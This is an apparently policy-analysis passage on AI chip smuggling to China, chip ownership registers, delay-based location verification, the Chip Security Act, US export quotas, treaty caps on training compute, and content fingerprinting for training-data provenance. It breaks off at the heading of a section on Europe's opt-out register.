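Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers took 466,000 AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. It estimates that these chips have as much computing power as 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Tavenner cites a similar number of chips, over 450,000, and compares it to the number in one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

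Epoch AI estimated total chip smuggling to China in two ways. It added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by how much each one probably sold. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. The first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI put that share between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

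Other estimates are close, but they share some of the same evidence. The analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by building on a 2024 figure from the think tank CNAS. The CNAS method also inspired Epoch AI's count of sellers. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock in those listings implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable.

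Customs data are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries' trade figures often disagree, but rarely by a factor of six.

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the investigative non-profit C4ADS, documents three routes. In the first, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of larger contracts and through companies without the proper credentials. In the second, traders sent 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The third relies on obscure ownership, as with Megaspeed, whose imports came to $4.6 billion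 and whose ultimate owners may have ties to China. The first two sums are tiny compared with Epoch AI's estimate, so they are better evidence of the routes chips take than of the number of chips involved.

A register would help with some of these routes more than others. It could show which reseller last held a chip that turned up at a Chinese university, if anyone outside China could read the chip's number. But Megaspeed could have registered every chip correctly and still hidden who really owned the company. It became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a new Singaporean company and a few weeks after Washington blocked sales to Chinese-owned firms anywhere. It had $5.7 million in cash at the end of that year but went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's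 Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), which draws on reporting by The New York Times.

In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), says that Nvidia has developed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that no company can stop it alone. Huang also denied that he had believed Megaspeed was diverting chips.

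Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed and got no clear answer. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that investigators now have to go to Nvidia and all its customers to work out how many chips each data centre received. With an ownership register, they could have looked this up, at least for chips whose owners had reported them honestly.

### Rented chips, old chips and Huawei's chips

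Even an accurate ownership register does not show who is using the chips. A Chinese developer can rent chips in Malaysia, and Megaspeed's main customer was the Chinese company Alibaba. Until recently, US rules generally allowed such renting.

The November rule requires a licence for chips that will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent is in China or certain other countries. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a large customer's computing between two buildings.

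Enforcing this requires knowing who is renting the chips. OHGOOD would have cloud companies report rentals within seven days, but these companies rent chips by the hour, so a tenant could be gone before its name reached the register. Tenants can also hide behind shell companies, as owners do.

A register would also start out missing the chips already sold. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China's legal purchases from foreign makers alone total more than 460,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figures imply a worldwide stock of around 22 million at the end of 2025. Honest owners could enrol their existing chips, using built-in keys if the chips have them, but smugglers would not. The gap would shrink over several years as newer chips made the old ones less important.

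A register would miss chips from makers that don't take part, and that gap may grow. Huawei reportedly produced 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, when roughly a million Nvidia GPUs reached China legally, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* attributes much of Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 to a stockpile of processors from TSMC, and forecasts that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC will have enough capacity to take over production. Bresnick notes that China still can't make enough advanced chips for its own companies. But a register under American control couldn't make Huawei take part, and the stockpile shows that even TSMC's output can end up with a company the US government wants to exclude.

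### What an owner loses by staying out

Chips with built-in keys meet the requirement for a lasting identity fairly well, and for now very few companies make them. Checking a chip takes little effort once it is running and connected, but sending an inspector to confirm that it is physically there takes much more.

Chip owners would have little need for a registry, because a chip works just as well unregistered. They do want software updates and spare parts from the maker, but software is easy to copy, and a closed data centre can run without contacting Nvidia.

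Keeping chips out of the registry can also be very profitable. Chips worth about $50 million at manufacturers' prices sold for $103 million in one case that Epoch AI lists, and $180 million worth sold for $230 million in another. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal within China, so the buyers there risk little. OHGOOD's plan included a deposit of perhaps 5% of a chip's price, refunded over five years if the owner's records stayed accurate. That might get careless owners to keep their records up to date, but it wouldn't deter a smuggler, because the deposit on a $40,000 chip is $2,000, while the markups in those two cases would be worth about $42,000 and $11,000.

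Large cloud companies have more to lose, because they need new chips every year or two. If makers and resellers refused to supply anyone whose registered chips had gone missing, these companies would have a strong reason to keep accurate records. One seller's refusal is not enough. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia chips from other companies that had bought them.

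## Can a registered chip's location be checked from a distance?

Visiting data centres to check a register is expensive. A chip that can sign messages allows a cheaper check over the internet, because the time the chip takes to answer limits how far away it can be. This method, known as ping-based or delay-based location verification, is prominent in a bill that the US Congress is close to passing.

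### Timing the reply

The test uses the same signed challenge that an inspector's computer can send, but also times the reply. It needs a landmark, a server whose position the checker already knows and trusts. The landmark sends the chip a random number, measures the time until the signed answer arrives, and then checks the signature.

Signals in glass fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so a chip that replies in *t* milliseconds is at most 100*t* km away. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply in 8 milliseconds, the chip must be within 800 km. It could be anywhere in peninsular Malaysia but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

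A determined smuggler might use a faster route than fibre. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond, which is why some financial traders pay for microwave links. A cautious checker can assume this higher speed and use a limit of 150*t* km.

| Reply time to Singapore | Farthest the chip can be, by fibre | Farthest the chip can be, by radio | Is Shenzhen ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
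| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km | Yes |
| 8 ms | 800 km | 1,200 km | Yes |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only if the signal went by fibre |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | No |

Real replies take longer than the minimum, because cables take detours, routers delay data and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit, so landmarks work best close to the chips. A landmark in Hanoi, about 130 km from the Chinese border, would need a reply within about 1.3 milliseconds to show that a chip was still in Vietnam.

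The method can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a CSET estimate that Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) takes from another news site. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that supports the bill, estimates about 50 miles (80 km). Either is accurate enough to distinguish between Malaysia and China, but not between neighbouring data centres.

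A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one doesn't show where it is, because it could come from Shenzhen or from the next building over a congested network. An owner can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so disguising the chip's internet address won't make a distant chip seem near. Timing also exposes a dummy server that passes each test on to the real chip in China. A round trip from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen takes at least 25 milliseconds by fibre, and a nearby landmark would detect the delay.

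Satellite positioning would be far more precise than timing, but a chip inside a data centre gets little or no signal, and its owner could feed it a false one. IAPS prefers timing because it is harder to fake and still precise enough to help enforce export controls.

### Chips that do not answer

A smuggler's obvious response is to leave the test unanswered. The landmark then gets no data on the chip's location, and without a register its operator wouldn't know that a reply was missing. A register would list which chips should answer and where each one should be, so the operator could identify any that didn't answer.

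A chip can also fail to respond for innocent reasons, such as a repair or a network fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a register lists a million exported chips, of which 5,000 have been smuggled into China and never respond. If 2% of the rest also fail to respond on a given day, that adds 19,900 chips. About one in five unresponsive chips is then smuggled, compared with one in 200 of all the chips. An inspector who follows up on unresponsive chips would find smuggled ones about 40 times as often as one who picks chips at random. The pattern of failures also helps, because faults are usually scattered, while chips in a smuggled shipment would all stop responding at once or never respond at all.

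The method can't locate chips that are switched off, in storage or in transit. Avellar notes this weakness for shipping and warehousing, where much of the diversion happens. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it, as Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner. A register could narrow the gap by setting a deadline for each chip's first response, though smugglers would still have until then to move it.

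Some data centres are cut off from the internet for security, so their chips can't respond to a landmark outside. The bill's supporters at the Center for AI Safety would have inspectors visit those sites instead.

Like an ownership record, a quick reply from a chip doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* made this objection in May 2025 about a GPU in Singapore, which might serve an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The objection is sound, but it applies to any check of location, including a visit.

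### Stolen keys

The timing test works only if the secret key has stayed inside the chip. If a smuggler extracts the key, a small computer near the landmark can sign the random numbers while the chip runs in China. One such computer could sign for thousands of chips, but the smuggler would need each chip's key. If a flaw let software read the keys, extracting them would cost much less than opening each chip in a laboratory.

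*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes recognising each GPU by measurable features of its hardware instead of by a stored key. The prototype re-identified up to 100% of chips in small-scale tests. A registry would need to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model, which is much harder because any two might have similar features.

### Which methods passed CSET's test

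CSET's 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares timing with other methods. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they looked at five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, timing, and working out a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

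They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. None of the other methods was secure enough, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough.

The team then compared the two that passed in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, estimating what each would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the software did. This makes sense because once the software exists, testing another chip costs almost nothing, while every visit takes up an inspector's time. A software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, according to an estimate in a paper from IAPS. Avellar says the Trump administration has requested $450 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security in fiscal year 2027 alone.

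Running ten million scenarios can show that the result holds under many combinations of assumptions, but not how smugglers would respond to tactics missing from the model. Feldgoise acknowledged that ping-based checks have serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. He expects them mainly to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. Physical inspections would still be useful for following up on those leads.

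Avellar's report for IAPS gives the US government three groups of options that could be working within about a year. The first group checks where chips are, using on-site inspections, video inspections and timing. The second checks who is buying them, by having exporters search company records for hidden owners. The third checks what the chips are for, by comparing a buyer's stated purpose with public information about its business.

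The last two would catch some cases that a location check would miss or detect too late. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. An exporter who compared an order of that size with the company's ordinary business might have asked questions before shipping, even though drug companies do use AI. Searching ownership records could also have raised doubts about Megaspeed. These searches work best before a sale, and Avellar warns that they can't replace continuous monitoring.

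CSET and IAPS disagree somewhat about video. CSET's team rejected it as insecure, while Avellar would allow it as a cheaper substitute for a visit but warns that an owner could stage the scene or generate it with AI. Avellar would check timing first, then use video or a visit if something looks wrong. That order limits the damage from a faked video only if a suspicious timing result still leads to a visit, because an owner who has already moved the chips also has a reason to fake the video.

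### The Chip Security Act

The bill that would make such checks compulsory dates from May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Under its main provisions, which Rehman quotes, the Commerce Department would have a year from the bill becoming law to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that are exported, re-exported, or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, as far as the techniques available at the time make that practicable.

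Timing is only one option. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements and ping-based signals, and calls the last the toughest. The bill's effect therefore depends heavily on which methods Commerce accepts. If exporters only had to state where their chips were, they could comply easily, but smugglers could also comply by lying. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* welcomes the flexibility and says companies choose the method, whereas Rehman reads the committee's text as leaving the choice to Commerce. CSET recommends a compromise in which companies may initially choose any method that meets all four of its criteria, as two methods currently do.

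Exporters would also have to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. The rule would allow a reasonable time for repairs and would also cover signs of tampering. This provision is well suited to ping-based checks because exporters would have to report a chip that went too long without responding, even if nobody knew where it was. A smuggler could therefore no longer escape notice by keeping the chip from responding.

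The original bill gave Commerce 180 days for both the mechanisms and the reporting rule, but the March version allows a year for each. Commerce would have two years from the bill's passage to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more to require them if it chose to. If the bill became law this month on those terms, basic checks might not start until December 2027, and stronger ones might not be compulsory until December 2030. Rehman suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines, and wants Commerce to act well before they expire.

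Section 6(c) would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. This record, built from exporters' reports, would be very close to a worldwide register of American-designed chips. Rehman argues that it should be compulsory, partly because governments could later use it to verify a treaty on AI. Without it, each exporter might know which of its own chips had stopped responding, but officials would have to combine the exporters' lists themselves to follow a chip from one company to another.

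The bill's prospects improved sharply on 3 December, when Senator Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed it and other chip measures. He had not signalled support for them before, according to Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed to attach the bill to the annual defence act. Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century.

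Two other bills would be included with it. One would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The leaders of both chambers had agreed to include all three but had not published the final text by 4 December, so the deadlines and definitions could still change. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring. If the final text accepts inventory software on its own, companies could comply with a method that CSET considers insecure.

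### Is it feasible, and is it safe?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that the reaction of Nvidia's own staff in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. Foster said that Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

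The technical evidence favours Foster. Nvidia's recent chips already have keys and can sign messages, and network engineers have long measured reply times. The Center for AI Safety points to working prototypes on Nvidia chips. It is fairer to call the method untested than infeasible, because a prototype on a few machines whose owners cooperate gives little evidence of how often chips that are where their owners say they are would fail the test across thousands of data centres, or how well the system would withstand smugglers trying to beat it.

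Another critic, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, warns that the required mechanisms could introduce new security weaknesses. Attackers could exploit the software that sends reports out of a data centre. A combined record of chip locations would interest foreign intelligence services, because it would show where the largest AI sites are. Customers abroad might also worry that the US government could use the reporting channel to switch off their chips.

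Supporters at the Center for AI Safety reply that timing needs only a software update, and that the chip's owner would control the software. Their method would use the secure channels that Nvidia already uses for remote attestation, in which a device sends a signed statement about its state that others can check. As long as the key stays secret, even an owner who tampers with the software can only delay or block a reply and can't make one arrive too early. The test also doesn't need to read the data that the chip is processing.

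The group also says that the bill prohibits dangerous features, but the clause it quotes only prevents the bill from being read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (a remote off switch or a control that stops the chip working outside an approved area). The clause doesn't by itself forbid a company to install such mechanisms. It also doesn't prevent accidental flaws in the reporting software, which only careful design and outside testing can reduce.

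### Nvidia makes its tool compulsory

On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive testified to the Senate, Nvidia said it would require its Fleet Intelligence software at "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. The software is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It uses communication delays and readings that servers send about themselves to assess whether chips are at authorised sites (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Customers can use the results to prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

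The announcement makes it hard for the industry to argue that remote checks can't be done. But the tool covered only just over 100,000 GPUs at the time, fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported. Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, reports that the attestation Fleet Intelligence relies on works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Many of the chips already abroad are older. Voltgrid News also reports that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be somewhere it is allowed.

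The requirement could also give neocloud companies a reason to stay on a register, if Nvidia refused new orders from those whose existing chips didn't respond to location checks. But Nvidia would lose revenue on each order it refused, and it has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what will happen to companies that decline.

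## Could computing power be allocated the way address blocks are?

The regional registries divided a pool of IPv4 addresses among everyone who wanted some. Nvidia can refuse a customer and the US government can refuse a licence, but neither decision divides up computing power in this way. In January 2025 the US published a rule that would have done so for most of the world. Several treaty proposals would instead limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model.

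### Units of computing power

A chip's speed is the number of arithmetic operations it can do in a second. An H100 can do at most 989.4 trillion a second on numbers 16 binary digits long, according to Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist. The total number of operations in a training run is the chips' combined speed multiplied by the time they run. Chips spend part of that time waiting for data, so their average speed is below their top speed. If they average 40% of it, 1,700 H100s do 10^24 operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) in about 17 days, and 50,000 H100s do a hundred times as many in about two months.

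An export official can't know how long a buyer will run a chip, so US export rules use a measure that depends on the chip alone. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) gives the formula for total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × *M* × *b*

*M* is how many trillion times a second the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The 2 counts the two operations in each of these steps, and *b* is the length of the numbers in binary digits, or bits. For an H100, the score is 989 × 16, or 15,824. The chip works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its score for them is the same. It scores only about 4,300 on the 64-bit numbers common in scientific simulation, but the rules use a chip's highest score. They exclude the doubled speeds that Nvidia lists for "sparse" data, where the chip can skip some of the zeros.

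TPP also leaves out memory. Nvidia's H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so the two have the same score, although the H200 is quicker at some AI work.

### 50,000 chips per country

The Biden administration released its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule, a week before it left office. The rule put countries into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and the UK, could buy advanced chips freely. Buyers in China, Macau and countries under US arms embargoes could expect a refusal, and every other country got a quota.

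The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) set that quota at 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. Dividing by 15,824 gives 49,924, which is within 0.2% of the "50,000 advanced GPUs" in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Officials would normally approve licences until a country reached its quota and refuse them afterwards. A government that gave Washington assurances about export controls and security could get up to twice the quota.

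Some purchases didn't count toward a country's quota. Each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, equivalent to 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and the White House expected this to cover the overwhelming majority of orders. Companies that met strict security standards could apply for their own quotas, up to the equivalent of 320,000 GPUs over two years for operations in one country. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out that chips below the control threshold, such as Nvidia's H20, didn't count either.

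The Bureau of Industry and Security planned to keep a public tally. Its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* included a dashboard that listed each country's quota and the TPP licensed so far. The dashboard was the part of the scheme most like an address registry, though it would have recorded licences, not chips. If a smuggler had moved licensed chips from Thailand to China, the chips would still have counted towards Thailand's total. The dashboard was last updated on 15 January 2025, the day the rule was published.

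### Why the quotas never took effect

Companies had 120 days to comply. In May 2025, as that period was ending, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule burdened American companies and damaged relations with the dozens of countries put in the second tier. Morrison Foerster also mentions protests from industry and from US allies and partners.

Critics objected to the rule's principle as well as its paperwork. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) argued that the rule implied a world in which a small group of countries dominated the rest, and that it might well have the opposite of its intended effect. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* called the rule perhaps the "most ambitious exercise of technological statecraft in modern history". Nobody can say whether the quotas would have worked, because no country was ever subject to one.

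### Licences without quotas

The rules that followed mostly leave officials to judge each application. One exception is a quota for China that the Federal Register (2026) published on 15 January. Officials can approve exports of the H200 and similar or weaker chips case by case, but only if the exporter ships no more than half as many units of a product to China and Macau as it ships to American customers. If Nvidia had supplied 400,000 H200s in the US, it could sell China up to 200,000. This limit rises automatically with production, so officials don't have to keep revising it. But it applies to each product separately, so China's total also depends on how many products qualify.

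In late February the Commerce Department circulated a draft that would have brought back worldwide licensing, with approval conditions that depended on the number of chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *US govt preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware*, orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have had a simplified review. For 200,000 chips run by one company in one country, the host government would have had to negotiate a deal with Washington that included investment in American AI infrastructure. TrendForce, citing Reuters, adds that orders of up to 100,000 might have needed assurances between governments. Buyers of small numbers of chips would have qualified for an exemption only if they ran software that stopped the chips from being linked into large clusters.

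The department withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason (Freifeld, *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, 2026). An official told Bloomberg Government that the discussions had been preliminary (*US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026). Three days later the department invited American companies to propose packages of chips, models and other AI technology for export. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes this invitation as one half of a new strategy and a tiered review of chip sales as the other. The tiered review matches the draft that the department had just withdrawn.

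Since then the controls have focused on Chinese companies outside China. On 31 May the bureau confirmed that a buyer with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it is, though officials disagreed about whether this had been in doubt, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). The November rule's threshold for renting to Chinese companies is roughly 760 H100s, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Data centres already above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future supplies. The rule exempts the systems that shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts, and the same document formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center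 Chip Rule* (2026).

A threshold like this determines which customers officials must examine. It doesn't entitle anyone to 760 chips or set the total number a country may have.

### Capping training by treaty

Treaty proposals usually limit the number of operations used to train a model, a measure that some laws already use to decide which models they cover. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil (2023), in *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, propose banning the development of any system above an agreed amount of computation and having the parties negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the ban. Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose something closer to a licence, which would let developers exceed the threshold only under audits overseen by a network of national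 AI safety institutes that could order them to pause.

The strictest of these plans comes from Aaron Scher and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. Their *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. It would also move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared facilities. This extremely low cluster limit would make a banned run outside those facilities very slow. At 40% of top speed, 16 H100s would need five years to reach 10^24 operations, while 100 would need under ten months.

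Besides counting chips, inspectors would have to know which runs belong to the same model so that they could add up the operations correctly. Otherwise, a developer could divide a banned run into ten permitted ones, each starting from the weights that the last one produced. The snapshots that Shavit suggested chips should store during training could help inspectors link the runs.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025), describes six largely independent layers of checks on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through programmes for whistleblowers. If each layer had an even chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, all six would miss it one time in 64. But a secret data centre would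 have no monitoring devices and no chips that reported to inspectors, so only the three layers that rely on people would apply. On the same assumptions, all three would miss a violation there one time in eight. Baker and colleagues say that much of the technology still has to be built or tested against serious attempts to defeat it.

Chips could also enforce a ration themselves. An H100 already counts its own operations, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proposals to add circuits that would limit that count to a maximum set by a licence, though no working prototypes exist. One design would scatter 10,000 small circuit blocks across the chip, taking up less than 1% of an H100's area. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but no single tamper-proof boundary would surround them.

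Metering of this kind would make chips depend on a registry, which they otherwise don't, because a chip whose owner left the registry would soon stop working. It would also let whoever issued the licences switch off other countries' data centres. Few governments would accept that from a rival, but if each government licensed its own chips, the registry would be relying on the parties it was meant to check.

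### Who decides how much a country needs?

The IPv4 pool had a fixed size, but the stock of AI chips grows every year. A quota of 50,000 H100s was about 0.2% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's figures. If the stock doubled, the same quota would be about 0.1%. So anyone allocating chips has to choose between fixed numbers, which soon go out of date, and shares, which require a reliable count of all the world's chips.

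Demand for computing power is harder to assess. A network applying for addresses could show how many customers and machines it had, and the registry could judge the request without asking whether the network deserved to grow. Granting the request took little from other networks, at least while the pool lasted, and gave them more people to communicate with.

A government asking for a million chips can also give evidence of need, such as its universities, hospitals and large population. But its rivals may object because it would use the chips well. The US restricts sales to China to keep Chinese developers behind, so proof that they could train better models with more chips is a reason to refuse. The Diffusion Rule didn't try to measure need, and gave India and Iceland the same quota although India has more than 3,000 times as many people.

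Address blocks were also harder than computing power to use without the registry's approval. A network that ran out of addresses couldn't simply use another network's from a distance, but a company in a country that has used up its chip quota can rent chips in another country. Rationing chips by location therefore doesn't limit how much computation each user gets. Treaties that cap each training run avoid this problem and the argument over national shares because the same cap applies to every developer, though it still has to be kept up to date.

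### A fixed cap buys more every year

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, one year after a fixed cap on training computation is set, developers could stay within it and train a model that would originally have needed six times the cap. After two years, they could train one that would have needed 36 times the cap.

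Something similar happened with IPv4 when providers learned to put thousands of customers behind a few addresses, which made the shortage easier to live with. A cap on training is meant to create a shortage, so finding ways to get more out of the same computing power defeats its purpose.

People usually reply that a treaty can lower the cap on a schedule. The table shows how far a cap of 10^24 operations would have to fall to keep capability constant, and how many H100s it would take to reach the lowered cap in 90 days at 40% of top speed.

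| Years since the cap was set | What a fixed cap buys, compared with the start | Lowered cap, in operations | H100s that reach the lowered cap in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 time | 10^24 | 325 |
| 1 | 6 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 54 |
| 2 | 36 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | 9 |
| 3 | 216 times | 4.6 × 10^21 | 2 |

At first, inspectors would look for clusters of hundreds of chips. After two years, nine chips could exceed the limit, and even Scher and colleagues' plan would not require anyone to declare a cluster that small. After three years, a single server with eight GPUs could exceed it in about 17 days. Inspectors would then have to check university departments and small companies, many of which would be doing work that was legal when they bought their machines.

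The decline might be slower than this. If efficiency only tripled each year, the same capped amount of computing would achieve nine times as much after two years. Some improvements may help large training runs more than small ones, and researchers often need large experiments to find them, so a cap could slow the efficiency gains that weaken it. Scher and colleagues don't rely on this slowdown and would also restrict some AI research. Research is much harder to inspect than a data centre because it can consist of a few people working on an idea.

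Setting a schedule also requires predicting efficiency years ahead. A cap that falls too slowly stops working, while one that falls too fast forbids harmless projects and gives members a reason to leave. A lower cap also can't undo training that was legal under the old one. Anyone who already has the resulting weights can keep using them and improve them with further training, starting from a point that newcomers are no longer allowed to reach.

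## Can training data and AI-generated content carry certificates of origin?

Many writers, photographers and publishers want to keep their work out of AI training, or to be paid for its use. Other people want to know whether a picture came from a camera or a model. Both groups need something like a certificate of origin, a record that stays with a piece of content and shows where it came from. Such a record is harder to keep for a picture than for a chip, because anyone can copy the picture without the record.

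### Naming a dataset, recognising a copy

Research archives give many datasets a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that leads to a web page about the data, but the archive can change the files without changing the DOI. A hash is stricter because it is a number computed from the contents. To identify a collection of a million files, a developer can hash each file, list the results and then hash the list. If anyone adds, removes or edits a file, the final hash changes.

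Some of the largest datasets for training image models contain only captions and web addresses. Two developers who download the images a year apart get different sets, because some pages have changed or vanished. The hash of the address list is the same for both, so they would have to hash the images to detect the difference.

Hashes cannot be used to recognise altered copies. If someone crops one row of pixels from a photo or changes a comma in an article, the new file has an entirely different hash. A photographer who registered a picture's hash would therefore miss most copies on the web.

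A small change to a work changes its content fingerprint only slightly. A simple method for pictures shrinks the image to 8 by 8 grey squares and records whether each is lighter or darker than average, which gives a fingerprint of 64 binary digits. A compressed copy's fingerprint might differ from the original's in two or three digits, while an unrelated picture's would differ in about 32. The International Standard Content Code (ISCC), a worldwide standard since 2024, combines codes for a work's description, content, meaning and raw data. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* says that such codes can match a work despite compression, cropping, minor edits or a new file format.

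Anyone using fingerprints has to decide how many digits may differ in a match. Suppose a developer checks a billion pictures against 6.6 million registered ones, and the fingerprint digits of unrelated pictures agree only by chance, like coin tosses.

| Digits allowed to differ, out of 64 | Expected false matches |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none |
| 4 | About 240 |
| 8 | About 1.8 million |
| 12 | About 1.5 billion |

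With a limit of eight digits, the developer would wrongly discard at most 0.2% of its pictures, a loss it could easily tolerate, but with a limit of twelve it would discard most of them. The true figures would be higher because real pictures resemble each other more than coin tosses do. Many have a bright sky at the top, for example. Requiring several codes to match would lower the figures.

Rewording is a harder problem. A paraphrased article may share hardly any phrases with the original. A code based on meaning could still match the two, but it could also match two reporters' independent accounts of the same football game. Copyright protects the wording of an article, not the facts in it, so similar meaning is weak evidence of copying.

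### Europe's plan for an opt-out register

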